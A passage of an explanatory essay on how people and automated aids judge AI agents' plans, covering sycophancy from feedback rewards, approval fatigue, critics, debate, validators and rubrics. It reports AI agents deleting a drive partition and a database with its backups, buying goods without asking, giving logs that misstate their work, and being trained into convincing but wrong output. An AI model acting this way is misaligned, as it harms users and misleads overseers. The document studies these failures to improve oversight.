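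The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

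The testers designed model behaviour at OpenAI and were not experts in the way that a dietitian judging a meal plan is. Although the company had discussed sycophancy before, the testers didn't explicitly report it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. They probably had an advantage over users because they knew how the model was supposed to behave and had spent a lot of time with it, while a user pressing a feedback button was reacting to a single answer.

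In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". That fits the argument for hindsight, since a person may enjoy hearing that her plan to quit her job is brilliant but regret quitting a month later. But this is the company's own early assessment, and the update included several changes, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the feedback buttons.

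### What automatic checks remove

Some tasks don't need a rater. A developer can run the model's program against a set of tests, or use a plan checker such as *VAL* on its plan for a puzzle with known rules. The developer then rewards the model only if the result is correct, so a confident tone doesn't increase the reward.

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on whether the answer was correct, or whether the program passed all the tests in the dataset, which averaged 34 per problem. Correctness improved on both tasks. In a smaller sample of 160 questions, the evaluators' false acceptance rate rose far less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

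The reward that had made wrong programs more convincing was also automatic, but it used only two simple tests. Protection against the problem therefore depends on how much the check covers. If a developer rewards a plan for running to the end in a simulator, impossible steps give the plan no advantage, but a hazardous step can still help it score well if the simulator leaves out the hazard.

Plans differ in how much of their quality a program can check.

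| Plan | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks in a given order | Every step and the goal | Nothing, unless they care about style |
| Install software | Whether it runs afterwards | Whether the changes create risks that no test covers |
| A week in Japan | Opening hours, connections and total cost | Whether these travellers would enjoy it |
| Treat an illness | Dose limits and known drug interactions | Whether it suits this patient and is worth the side effects |
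| Test a research idea | Whether the code runs | Whether the idea is worth the time |

For the last column, developers need either ratings from people or a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or model can apply. Both can miss a fault that nobody involved knows about, so the selection problem remains for that part of the plan. Automatic checks can still reduce how much people have to judge. If a program has already rejected every itinerary with an impossible connection, the travellers can concentrate on whether they want to take the trip.

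Rewarding only correctness can also make good output harder to approve. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, its explanations did not improve and were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. A model trained this way on plans might find the right steps without learning to explain them, so a reviewer might reject a good plan.

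## Approving an AI agent's plan in everyday use

People who use AI agents have to judge plans while trying to get something else done. The agent proposes a plan or a single action, the user accepts, changes or refuses it, and the agent carries out what the user allows. Nobody compares the user's decision with an expert's, and a user who makes a mistake can lose money or files within seconds.

### The approval step

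*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. If a user asks it to buy tickets to a local museum, the agent first shows a plan, which the user can edit, for example by telling it to use the museum's own website instead of a reseller's. The user can take over the browser while the agent works, and the agent needs the user's approval before it pays or does anything else it can't reverse.

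Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed the user's approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It can also present a whole plan for the user to approve.

Users can catch some problems when approving an agent's actions that they couldn't have caught when approving its plan. For example, a user might approve a plan to buy museum tickets for Saturday without knowing that Saturday will be sold out and the agent will choose Sunday instead. She can catch the change when the agent asks to pay, if she reads the date.

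Approving an agent's plan in everyday use differs from rating plans for training. A rater's answer is one label among thousands, but a user is the only judge, and the agent acts on her answer. She may also face dozens of requests a day, with little time for each. Even someone who catches 70% of flawed plans has about a 97% chance of approving at least one if she sees ten of them. But she knows what she wants better than a rater does, and she can ask the agent questions.

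### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were safe.

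Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently treat plans differently from single commands. In many of these rejections, users are probably asking for a different approach. Suppose one plan in ten would fail or cause harm. Even if users rejected all of those, they would also have to reject about a third of the sound plans to reach 39%.

Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

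To test how carefully people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

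The testers had none of their own work at risk, and some may have assumed the test environment was safe to damage. People who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. It made that check the default for several paid plans in August 2026. Still, even 17% is a low rate for commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

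### Finding mistakes in an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people more time and more information. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Reading the plan more carefully would not have revealed the estimate, because the agent made it only after failing to find the price. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to an online food order and believed this, although the basket contained only two.

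The second study compared three summaries of finished work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used for different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who approved a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A good plan can therefore make people overlook mistakes in how the agent carried it out.

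For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant part of the agent's log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with one like Magentic-UI's. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Usual interface | New interface |
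|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after approving a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two verdicts out of 48, both on sound answers, of which participants had rejected two with the usual interface. Calculating from the published averages, we find that participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface therefore didn't help them catch more errors, but it made them more confident when they approved a wrong answer.

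The design may explain the added confidence. The researchers marked each requirement as met, unmet or unknown from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. But with only 12 participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The time saved could be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the rise in confidence just excludes zero.

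### What programming experience changed

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether knowledge of the subject helps. Its 36 participants, who could all program in Python at least a little, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

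In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this. A participant could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

| Programming level | Participants | Silent defects found and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
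| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, and neither did experience with language models in the errands study by He and colleagues. Knowing how to program is closer to having the domain model, because a reviewer who can program can tell what the code will do and which cases might break it.

Experts probably do better because they know what to test. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. They recognized the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more without a targeted test. Dissanayake and colleagues do not report these stages separately for beginners and advanced programmers. But most failures occurred before participants had seen any relevant evidence, so difficulty repairing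 code cannot be the main cause of those failures overall.

Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Across all experience levels, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix the silent defect. A beginner's confidence is therefore a poor indicator of whether she needs help.

The beginners' result amounts to only two defects out of 12, and success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. The beginners could also read simple programs. An office worker who approves commands she can't read would presumably do worse, but no one like her took part.

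Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. Still, it would be a problem if a single success were enough to make users relax, because a good agent succeeds most of the time.

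### What approval buys

A short formula shows how far a user's approval lowers the share of flawed plans. Let π be the share of proposed plans that are flawed, *m* the user's false acceptance rate, and *f* her false rejection rate. She approves π*m* of all proposals as flawed plans and (1 − π)(1 − *f*) as sound ones, so the fault rate among approved plans is:

π*m* / (π*m* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*))

Suppose 10% of an agent's plans are flawed, and the user accepts 30% of the flawed plans and rejects 5% of the sound ones. The fault rate among the plans she approves is:

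0.03 / (0.03 + 0.855) ≈ 3.4%

Out of 1,000 plans, she rejects 70 of the 100 flawed ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones. If she could not tell flawed plans from sound ones (d′ = 0), *m* would equal 1 − *f* and the formula would reduce to π. In that case, 10% of the plans she approved would be flawed, however many she rejected.

The next table applies the formula to error rates from the experiments, still assuming that 10% of proposals are flawed.

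| Reviewer | *m* | *f* | Fault rate after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up user above | 30% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Employees judging an agent's answers, usual interface | 46% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Paid testers reading permission prompts | 86% | 3% | 9.0% |
| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 3% | 9.8% |
| People who could only read the errand plans | 87% | 13% | 10.0% |

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, so the 3% comes from the refusal rate of ordinary Claude Code users. The rows also cover different kinds of decisions, and some of the employees' five-minute checks amounted to redoing the task. The employees' checks cut the fault rate roughly in half, while the testers' approvals hardly changed it.

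The formula also leaves out the user's time. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who catches 70% of dangerous commands reads about 1,400 prompts for each one she stops, and a user who catches 13.6% reads about 7,400. If a developer removes enough routine prompts that one in ten of the rest is dangerous, those numbers fall to about 14 and 74. This is a strong argument for asking for approval less often, even if people read each prompt no more carefully than before.

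### The dispute over human approval

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Someone who lets an agent do the work gets less practice at the task, loses track of what the agent is doing, and becomes used to approving its requests. When something unusual goes wrong, she has to step in with less skill and less knowledge of the situation than if she had done the work herself. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation.

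Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the problem could make itself worse. If developers train agents on approvals from tired users, the agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, as in RLHF when raters can't check the work. Users would then be even less likely to review plans carefully. This is a prediction that the paper does not measure in agents.

The evidence for a short-term loss of attention is stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of skill. The paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which fits the argument about fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument for a lasting loss of skill largely on research into other kinds of automation, studies of generative AI and users' own reports. In the coding experiment, people who often delegated work to agents found about as many defects as those who delegated less often,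 which doesn't support such a loss. But the comparison was small and didn't track people over time, so it can't rule one out.

An Anthropic analysis of Claude Code, summarized in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. The interruptions could mean that these users are watching more closely, or that they give the agent more freedom to go wrong.

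One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent needs the user to authorize actions while its plan is running. That makes the task harder, but people may still learn to do it better.

Others accept that nobody can review every step and want agents to ask for approval only when a step is risky or hard to undo. Evidence of reviewer fatigue and the rarity of faults support this approach, and several developers have independently built agents that work this way. Their choices show that the approach is practical, but not that users make better decisions when they receive fewer requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

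The experiment with paid testers gives some reason to doubt that reserving approval for risky steps will work. The testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automated check blocked. If the check had left the final decision to them, and they had decided the same way, 85% of those commands would have run. People would probably be more careful with a rare request that came with a warning, but the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The warning, the smaller number of requests or the higher stakes would have to raise that rate considerably.

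Someone also has to decide in advance which steps are risky. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 reported incidents with AI systems and concluded that an approval checkpoint would miss some of the failures. In one, Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear a project's cache of temporary files and deleted an entire drive partition. Clearing a cache sounds routine, so a rule based on the purpose of a step might not have flagged it. In another, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene once it had started. The incidents come from public reports, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

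The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to save users' attention for decisions that need human judgement and to require explicit checks before consequential actions. But they don't think this is enough, and they also want organizations to give reviewers breaks, keep their skills in practice and test whether they still notice errors. The results on programming experience support part of their argument, since people who knew little about the code missed most defects even with only six short tasks to review.

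Approval is most likely to work when the user already knows enough to judge the request. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him. If it had shown him the price and asked first, he could have decided without any technical knowledge. But a user asked to approve a command to clear a cache may agree with the purpose and still be unable to tell that the command will erase her drive.

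## What helps a non-expert judge a plan

People miss faults in plans for different reasons, so no single aid helps everyone. Someone who knows the rules but loses track of them over ten steps can use a program to track them, but the program won't help someone who doesn't know the rules unless another person has written them down. Other aids point out possible faults, present the case for and against an answer, or turn an expert's knowledge into a checklist. Researchers have tested several of these aids with people, though rarely on plans.

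### Checking a plan against written rules

VAL, the plan checker by Howey and colleagues, checks a plan against the starting situation, the goal and the domain model, which must all be written in a formal language such as PDDL, the standard one for planning problems. If VAL reaches an action that cannot go ahead, it reports the action and the missing precondition. Given a set of kitchen rules and the four-step milk plan, it would report that taking out the milk requires an open fridge door. This saves the reader from having to notice the gap herself, though she still has to understand the report.

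In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether error reports from VAL, a program that checks plans, could help a model repair its own plans. For each of three types of puzzle, they took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed, gave it the errors that VAL found, and allowed up to 15 rounds of corrections.

| Puzzle | Problems solved after feedback | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 | 3.7 |
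| Logistics (deliveries by truck and plane) | 35 of 50 | 3.3 |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 5 of 50 | 7.0 |

The disguised puzzle kept the same rules but changed "pick up" to "attack" and "hand empty" to "harmony". VAL could check these plans as easily as the others, but GPT-4 could seldom use VAL's reports to fix them. A lay reader may have similar trouble with a report full of technical terms, accepting that the plan fails without knowing how to repair it.

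Models have since improved a great deal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 much harder problems and counted only plans that passed VAL. In its updated results, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245 problems, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced the meaningful names.

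But it failed on 115 of the ordinary problems, and its success ranged from 45 out of 45 in one puzzle to 15 out of 45 in another. Armony and colleagues, using different problems, found that only 46% of the same model's plans were valid. So a model's average score is a poor guide to whether a particular plan will work. Some of the valid plans that Corrêa and colleagues collected had hundreds of steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Nobody could reliably check a plan that long by reading it, so a validator remains useful even when the model is good.

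### Who certifies the rules

A validator can approve a bad plan if its rules are wrong. This matters more now that language models can write the rules too. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which models translate problems from ordinary language into PDDL and a conventional planning program then produces the plan. On four sets of puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49% by itself and 90% to 100% with this method. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% to 99% either way. The planning program guarantees that its plans follow the rules it was given, but not that those rules describe the world correctly.

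In an earlier experiment, *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) examined rules that GPT-4 had written for 41 actions. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors. Three were syntax errors, which a program can detect. The other 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. For example, GPT-4's rule for picking up an object from a piece of furniture did not require that the object have nothing on top of it. A validator using this rule would approve a plan to lift a plate from under a stack of pans.

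GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors in the planning rules after 59 messages in ordinary language. Guan and colleagues argue that correcting the rules once is better than correcting every plan, because later plans can reuse them. With the corrected rules, a conventional program found valid plans for 95% of household tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-4 working alone.

The researchers also had GPT-4 translate the rules into plain language so that people who didn't know PDDL could review them. This could work well for household tasks. One correction was that nobody can pick up a piece of food after mashing it, which anyone who cooks could have pointed out. But a non-expert is no more likely to notice a missing precondition in a list of rules for a centrifuge than in a plan, so someone who knows centrifuges has to certify the list.

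Even rules without errors leave things out. The conventional program occasionally put an unneeded knife on a toaster, which the rules allowed but few people would want.

A plan in ordinary language needs translating before a validator can check it, and the translation can introduce further errors. If a model's wording doesn't match a permitted action, the checker in *LexiCon* (2025) replaces it with the permitted action whose spelling is most similar, so it may approve a slightly different plan from the one the user reads. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a language model translates the plan, and the checker can return "unknown" as well as "valid" or "invalid". A user who mistakes "unknown" for approval is trusting a plan that the checker hasn't confirmed is valid.

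### Trial runs

A trial run shows the user what a plan leads to, much as simulated outcomes do for raters in *RLHS*. *PerceptTwin* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a robot's surroundings in simulation and carries out the plan there. A language model then compares the situation before and after, including where objects are and how they relate. It checks whether the plan makes sense for the task and whether people would want the result.

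Comparing only the states before and after a plan can miss a hazard that occurs partway through. If the bleach plan ends with a flush, the toilet is clean and the bowl holds no chemicals, so the comparison won't show the dangerous mixture. Checking the state after every action could reveal it if the simulator included the chemistry, but *PerceptTwin* notes that this is resource-intensive.

For software, a program can often inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two automatic checks against human verdicts on 120 completed computer tasks. A verifier with fixed rules matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%). A language model that read the agent's log and screenshots matched it on 95 (79%). The model sometimes had access to only a small part of a terminal window and had to guess the rest.

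These checks came after the agent had finished, but a developer could run a plan on a copy of the user's files and show her the result before asking for approval. If the plan erased a folder, she would find out while the original was still safe. A test copy helps less with a payment or an email, because the outcome depends partly on how other people respond.

### AI critics and judges

An AI critic is a language model that points out possible faults in another model's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a code critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the code. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did.

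Some reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, change or delete. They wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They also caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues attribute the unaided reviewers' results mainly to shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, both of which a critic can help with.

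These reviewers could program, and they often deleted the critic's comments. A non-expert would find it harder to tell a real fault from an invented one. Longer critiques included more real faults and more invented ones, so asking a critic to be thorough can make it stricter without making it better at telling good work from bad.

False alarms matter most when few plans are flawed. Suppose 10 plans out of 100 are flawed, and a critic flags 8 of them along with about 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 31% of the flags are justified. A reader who rejects every flagged plan catches most of the flawed plans but also loses a fifth of the sound ones. She could do better if the critic made specific claims she could check. For example, "Bleach and this limescale remover release chlorine" is easier to look up than "this plan may be unsafe".

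In their study of web agents, Aghzal and colleagues agreed with the LLM judge on 41 of 50 verdicts about whether a step had achieved its purpose and 43 of 50 about whether the whole task had succeeded. Both kinds of verdict concern finished work, but judging a plan in advance means predicting what would happen. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that models were no better at verifying plans than at writing them.

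In *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot study, an LLM judge rejected all five plans it was given, so its verdicts could not help a user choose between them. The rejections may have been sensible, since only 1 of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave the right answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs that did not.

The same judge may also give different verdicts on the same plan. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini evaluate the same set of GPT-5.4's plans three times. The measured success rate varied by an average of 6.8 percentage points across seven tasks, and by 12 points on a task about arranging meetings. Among 50 plans, 12 points is six verdicts, and more may have changed because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

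GPT-5-mini also had the correct answer to compare with each plan, whereas someone asking a chatbot about her own plan has no such answer to give it. She could ask several times and treat conflicting verdicts as a warning, but verdicts that agree may all repeat the same mistake. The model may also miss the same problems she does. Both Jha and Szymanski et al. found that LLM judges agreed more often with ordinary people than with experts.

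### Debate before a non-expert

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the hope is that the judge can recognize the better argument on a question she could not have answered alone.

Debate helped weaker judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Optimizing the debaters to be persuasive helped further. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains that debate has not consistently improved on judges' direct answers when the debaters had no such hidden text.

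*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued over a claim for three rounds. In others, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. Participants could ask questions in both kinds of session.

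Carro and colleagues used less familiar scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Most participants read a short debate, and one group instead questioned a single adviser.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a model they knew was usually right. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, a simple form of debate.

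| Study and aid | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers | 55% (both groups) | 73% |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation only | 55% (both groups) | 69% |

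Debate did better than a single adviser in the first two studies, but the comparison was weak because that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the COVID-19 study, only 49% of people who started with the right answer still had it after such an adviser contradicted them. Most AI assistants are right more than half the time about familiar subjects. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the model was right 75% of the time, so people would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. Neither group scored higher than this, and seeing arguments for both answers brought no statistically significant gain overall.

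Those arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but also less inclined to adopt the model's answer. That trade-off probably would not be worthwhile for a restaurant booking, but it could be for a plan that might be unsafe, because wrongly accepting such a plan may do far more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

Carro and colleagues also found only a modest improvement from debate. It was statistically significant, but the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and a final score of 58% in a group that small is compatible with guessing between two answers. Majority votes by several people who had read the debate scored 63%, or 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Discussion after the debate brought no further improvement. Debate helped some AI judges and made others less accurate.

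Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that every oversight method in one comparison worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

None of the studies with human judges used plans, but a debate could make a long plan easier to judge by narrowing the dispute to one step. If one model claims that the cleaning plan produces chlorine and the other denies it, the reader can ignore the brush and the waiting time, but she still has to decide which model is right about chlorine. She could look this up, but in a second study by Recchia and colleagues, online research made people more confident in a model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

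A debater that has to attack every plan will have to make weak or false objections to the good ones, which may lead readers to reject more of them. A test of debate on plans would therefore need to measure false rejections as well as false acceptances.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement of a plan into separate questions, some of which a non-expert can answer even if she could not have thought of them. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, produced rubrics for research plans automatically:

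1. A language model read a published paper and described the problem that its researchers had faced.
2. It wrote 15 features that a good plan for solving the problem must have, based on the full paper.
3. Another model chose the ten best.
4. A grader compared a new plan with each of the ten, and also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. These covered matters such as cost, ethics, vagueness and overlooked flaws.
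5. The plan earned a point for each feature that it included without breaking any guideline. The score was the share of points earned.

One problem was to improve the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. Some rubric items repeated requirements from the problem, such as full automation. Others came from the paper's solution, such as knowing when to stop revising the instructions. A reader without the paper might never have thought to ask about that.

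Goel and colleagues used the scores to train a language model. The grader was a copy of the same model from before training, so its only advantage over the planner was the rubric. In 225 hours of work, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. They also approved 84% of the rubrics.

These results are encouraging for rubrics as a source of training rewards. But the experts compared only the written plans, and Si and colleagues found that ratings of AI research ideas fell after people carried them out. The 16% of rubrics that experts did not approve could lead a non-expert to demand something unnecessary. A good plan may also score poorly on a rubric based on one paper if it solves the problem differently.

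The average score can hide a serious fault. A cleaning plan that meets nine out of ten criteria gets 0.9, whether the missing one is "rinse the brush" or "never mix bleach with acid". Failing some criteria should be enough to reject a plan. Goel and colleagues also found that training made plans much longer, partly because a longer plan is likely to address more criteria. They imposed a strict length limit on the final plan, and anyone using a rubric to choose between plans may need one too.

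Each question on a rubric is also a chance to make a mistake. In *OpenComputer*, the LLM judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual checklist items, and the fixed verifier, using the same checklists, agreed on 97.3%. If errors were independent, the judge would agree with people on all ten items of a ten-item checklist 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the verifier.

### Sending plans to an expert

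Experts don't have time to read every plan, so a developer can send them only the riskiest kinds, for example plans that involve prescription medicines, mains electricity or deleting files. This works even if the user notices nothing wrong. It fails when the developer's list of risks leaves out a hazard or the plan describes a dangerous action in harmless terms, as with the agent that set out to clear a cache and erased a drive partition.

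Another option is to have several non-experts judge each plan and consult an expert when they disagree. Suppose 10% of plans are flawed and five people judge each plan independently, each rejecting 5% of the sound plans. How reliable their agreement is depends on the type of flaw.

| Fault | Chance that one person rejects the flawed plan | Flawed plans that all five approve | Share of flawed plans among those that all five approve |
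|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to a careful reader | 40% | 8% | 1% |
| Visible only with expert knowledge | 5% | 77% | 10% |

For the second kind of fault, people reject flawed plans no more often than sound ones, so the risk is still 10% when they all approve a plan. An expert who reviews only disputed plans never sees 77% of the flawed ones. Non-experts may agree only because none of them knows about the hazard, so their agreement is a poor reason to skip the expert.

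Discussion can make agreement even less informative. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of seven copies of the same language model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often (27.8%) than correct ones (11.1%). People may behave differently, but a developer can avoid the problem by recording each person's verdict before the discussion.

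A developer could also send an expert the plans that users feel unsure about. In the debate experiments, human judges were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, compared with 61% overall. But only 28% of verdicts met this threshold, so experts would have to handle the other 72%, and a quarter of the verdicts they did not see would still be wrong. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people were highly confident in most of the cases where they had failed to fix a hidden defect.

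Each of these rules can miss flaws, so experts should also check a random sample of the plans that everyone else approved. If 5% of those plans are flawed, an expert who recognizes every flaw needs to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed plan. If 1% are flawed, she needs to check about 300. A random sample will miss most individual flaws, but it can reveal a kind of flaw that the other rules miss.

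### Testing raters with planted faults

A developer can measure how well a reviewer judges plans by including some with known faults and some known to be sound. Calculating d′, which measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds apart, requires the rejection rate for each. Anthropic's test of permission prompts did not give a d′ because it lacked the refusal rate for safe commands.

The CriticGPT experiment shows how to make a test with planted faults. Contractors edited code to insert a subtle bug and wrote an explanation of it. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which helped to exclude bugs that were too easy. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find, and more severe on average, than those that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's ordinary work. A rater's score on planted faults may therefore differ from her performance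 on real work.

A dietitian could take a sound meal plan for a patient with kidney disease, replace the salt with a potassium salt substitute, and note why the change is dangerous. One rater would then judge the altered plan and another the original. The two versions would be nearly identical in length and style, so raters could not use those as clues.

A short test gives only a rough result. Suppose a rater rejects 14 of 20 flawed plans and 4 of 20 sound ones. Her d′ is 1.37, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.2. With 100 flawed plans, 100 sound ones and the same rates, the interval would run from about 1.0 to 1.7. Each kind of error also needs its own test. Testing seven kinds with 20 flawed plans each would take nearly 12 hours at five minutes per plan, not counting the time to read sound plans.

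The proportion of flawed plans can also affect a test's result. If half the plans are flawed and the rater realizes this, she may be more suspicious than she would be at work. A developer could instead include one flawed plan in every 20, but would then need 400 plans to test her on 20 flawed ones.

The answer key used to score raters also needs checking. La Malfa and colleagues found that a widely used set of tests included some calendar problems with several valid solutions but accepted only one solution to each. A rater who approved another valid solution would be marked wrong and would seem less skilled than she is.

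Planted faults might also help people learn. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition include prompt feedback, which raters rarely get from plans that nobody carries out. A developer could tell raters after each test plan which faults they missed. The developer would then have to test them with new examples to find out whether they had learned to recognize a kind of hazard or just the examples they had seen.

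### Matching the aid to the error

The next table lists a suggested aid for each of the seven kinds of error in the dinner-party plan. The suggestions are based on how the aids work, because no experiment has compared them all on the same set of faulty plans.

| Error | Aid that could expose it | What the aid depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A missing step that the reader fills in | Validator | A written rule for the condition, such as a hot oven |
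| An unmet precondition | Validator or AI critic | Correct rules, or a reader who can check the critic's claim |
| A wrong quantity | Rubric with permitted amounts | The right range for this recipe or patient |
| Steps that undo each other | Validator or trial run | A full account of what each action changes |
| A limit on the whole plan | Program that adds up times and costs | Correct figures for every step |
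| A hidden assumption | Questions to the user, or a trial run on a copy of her system | Current facts about her kitchen or computer |
| An omitted hazard | AI critic, expert's rubric or expert | Someone or something that knows about the hazard |

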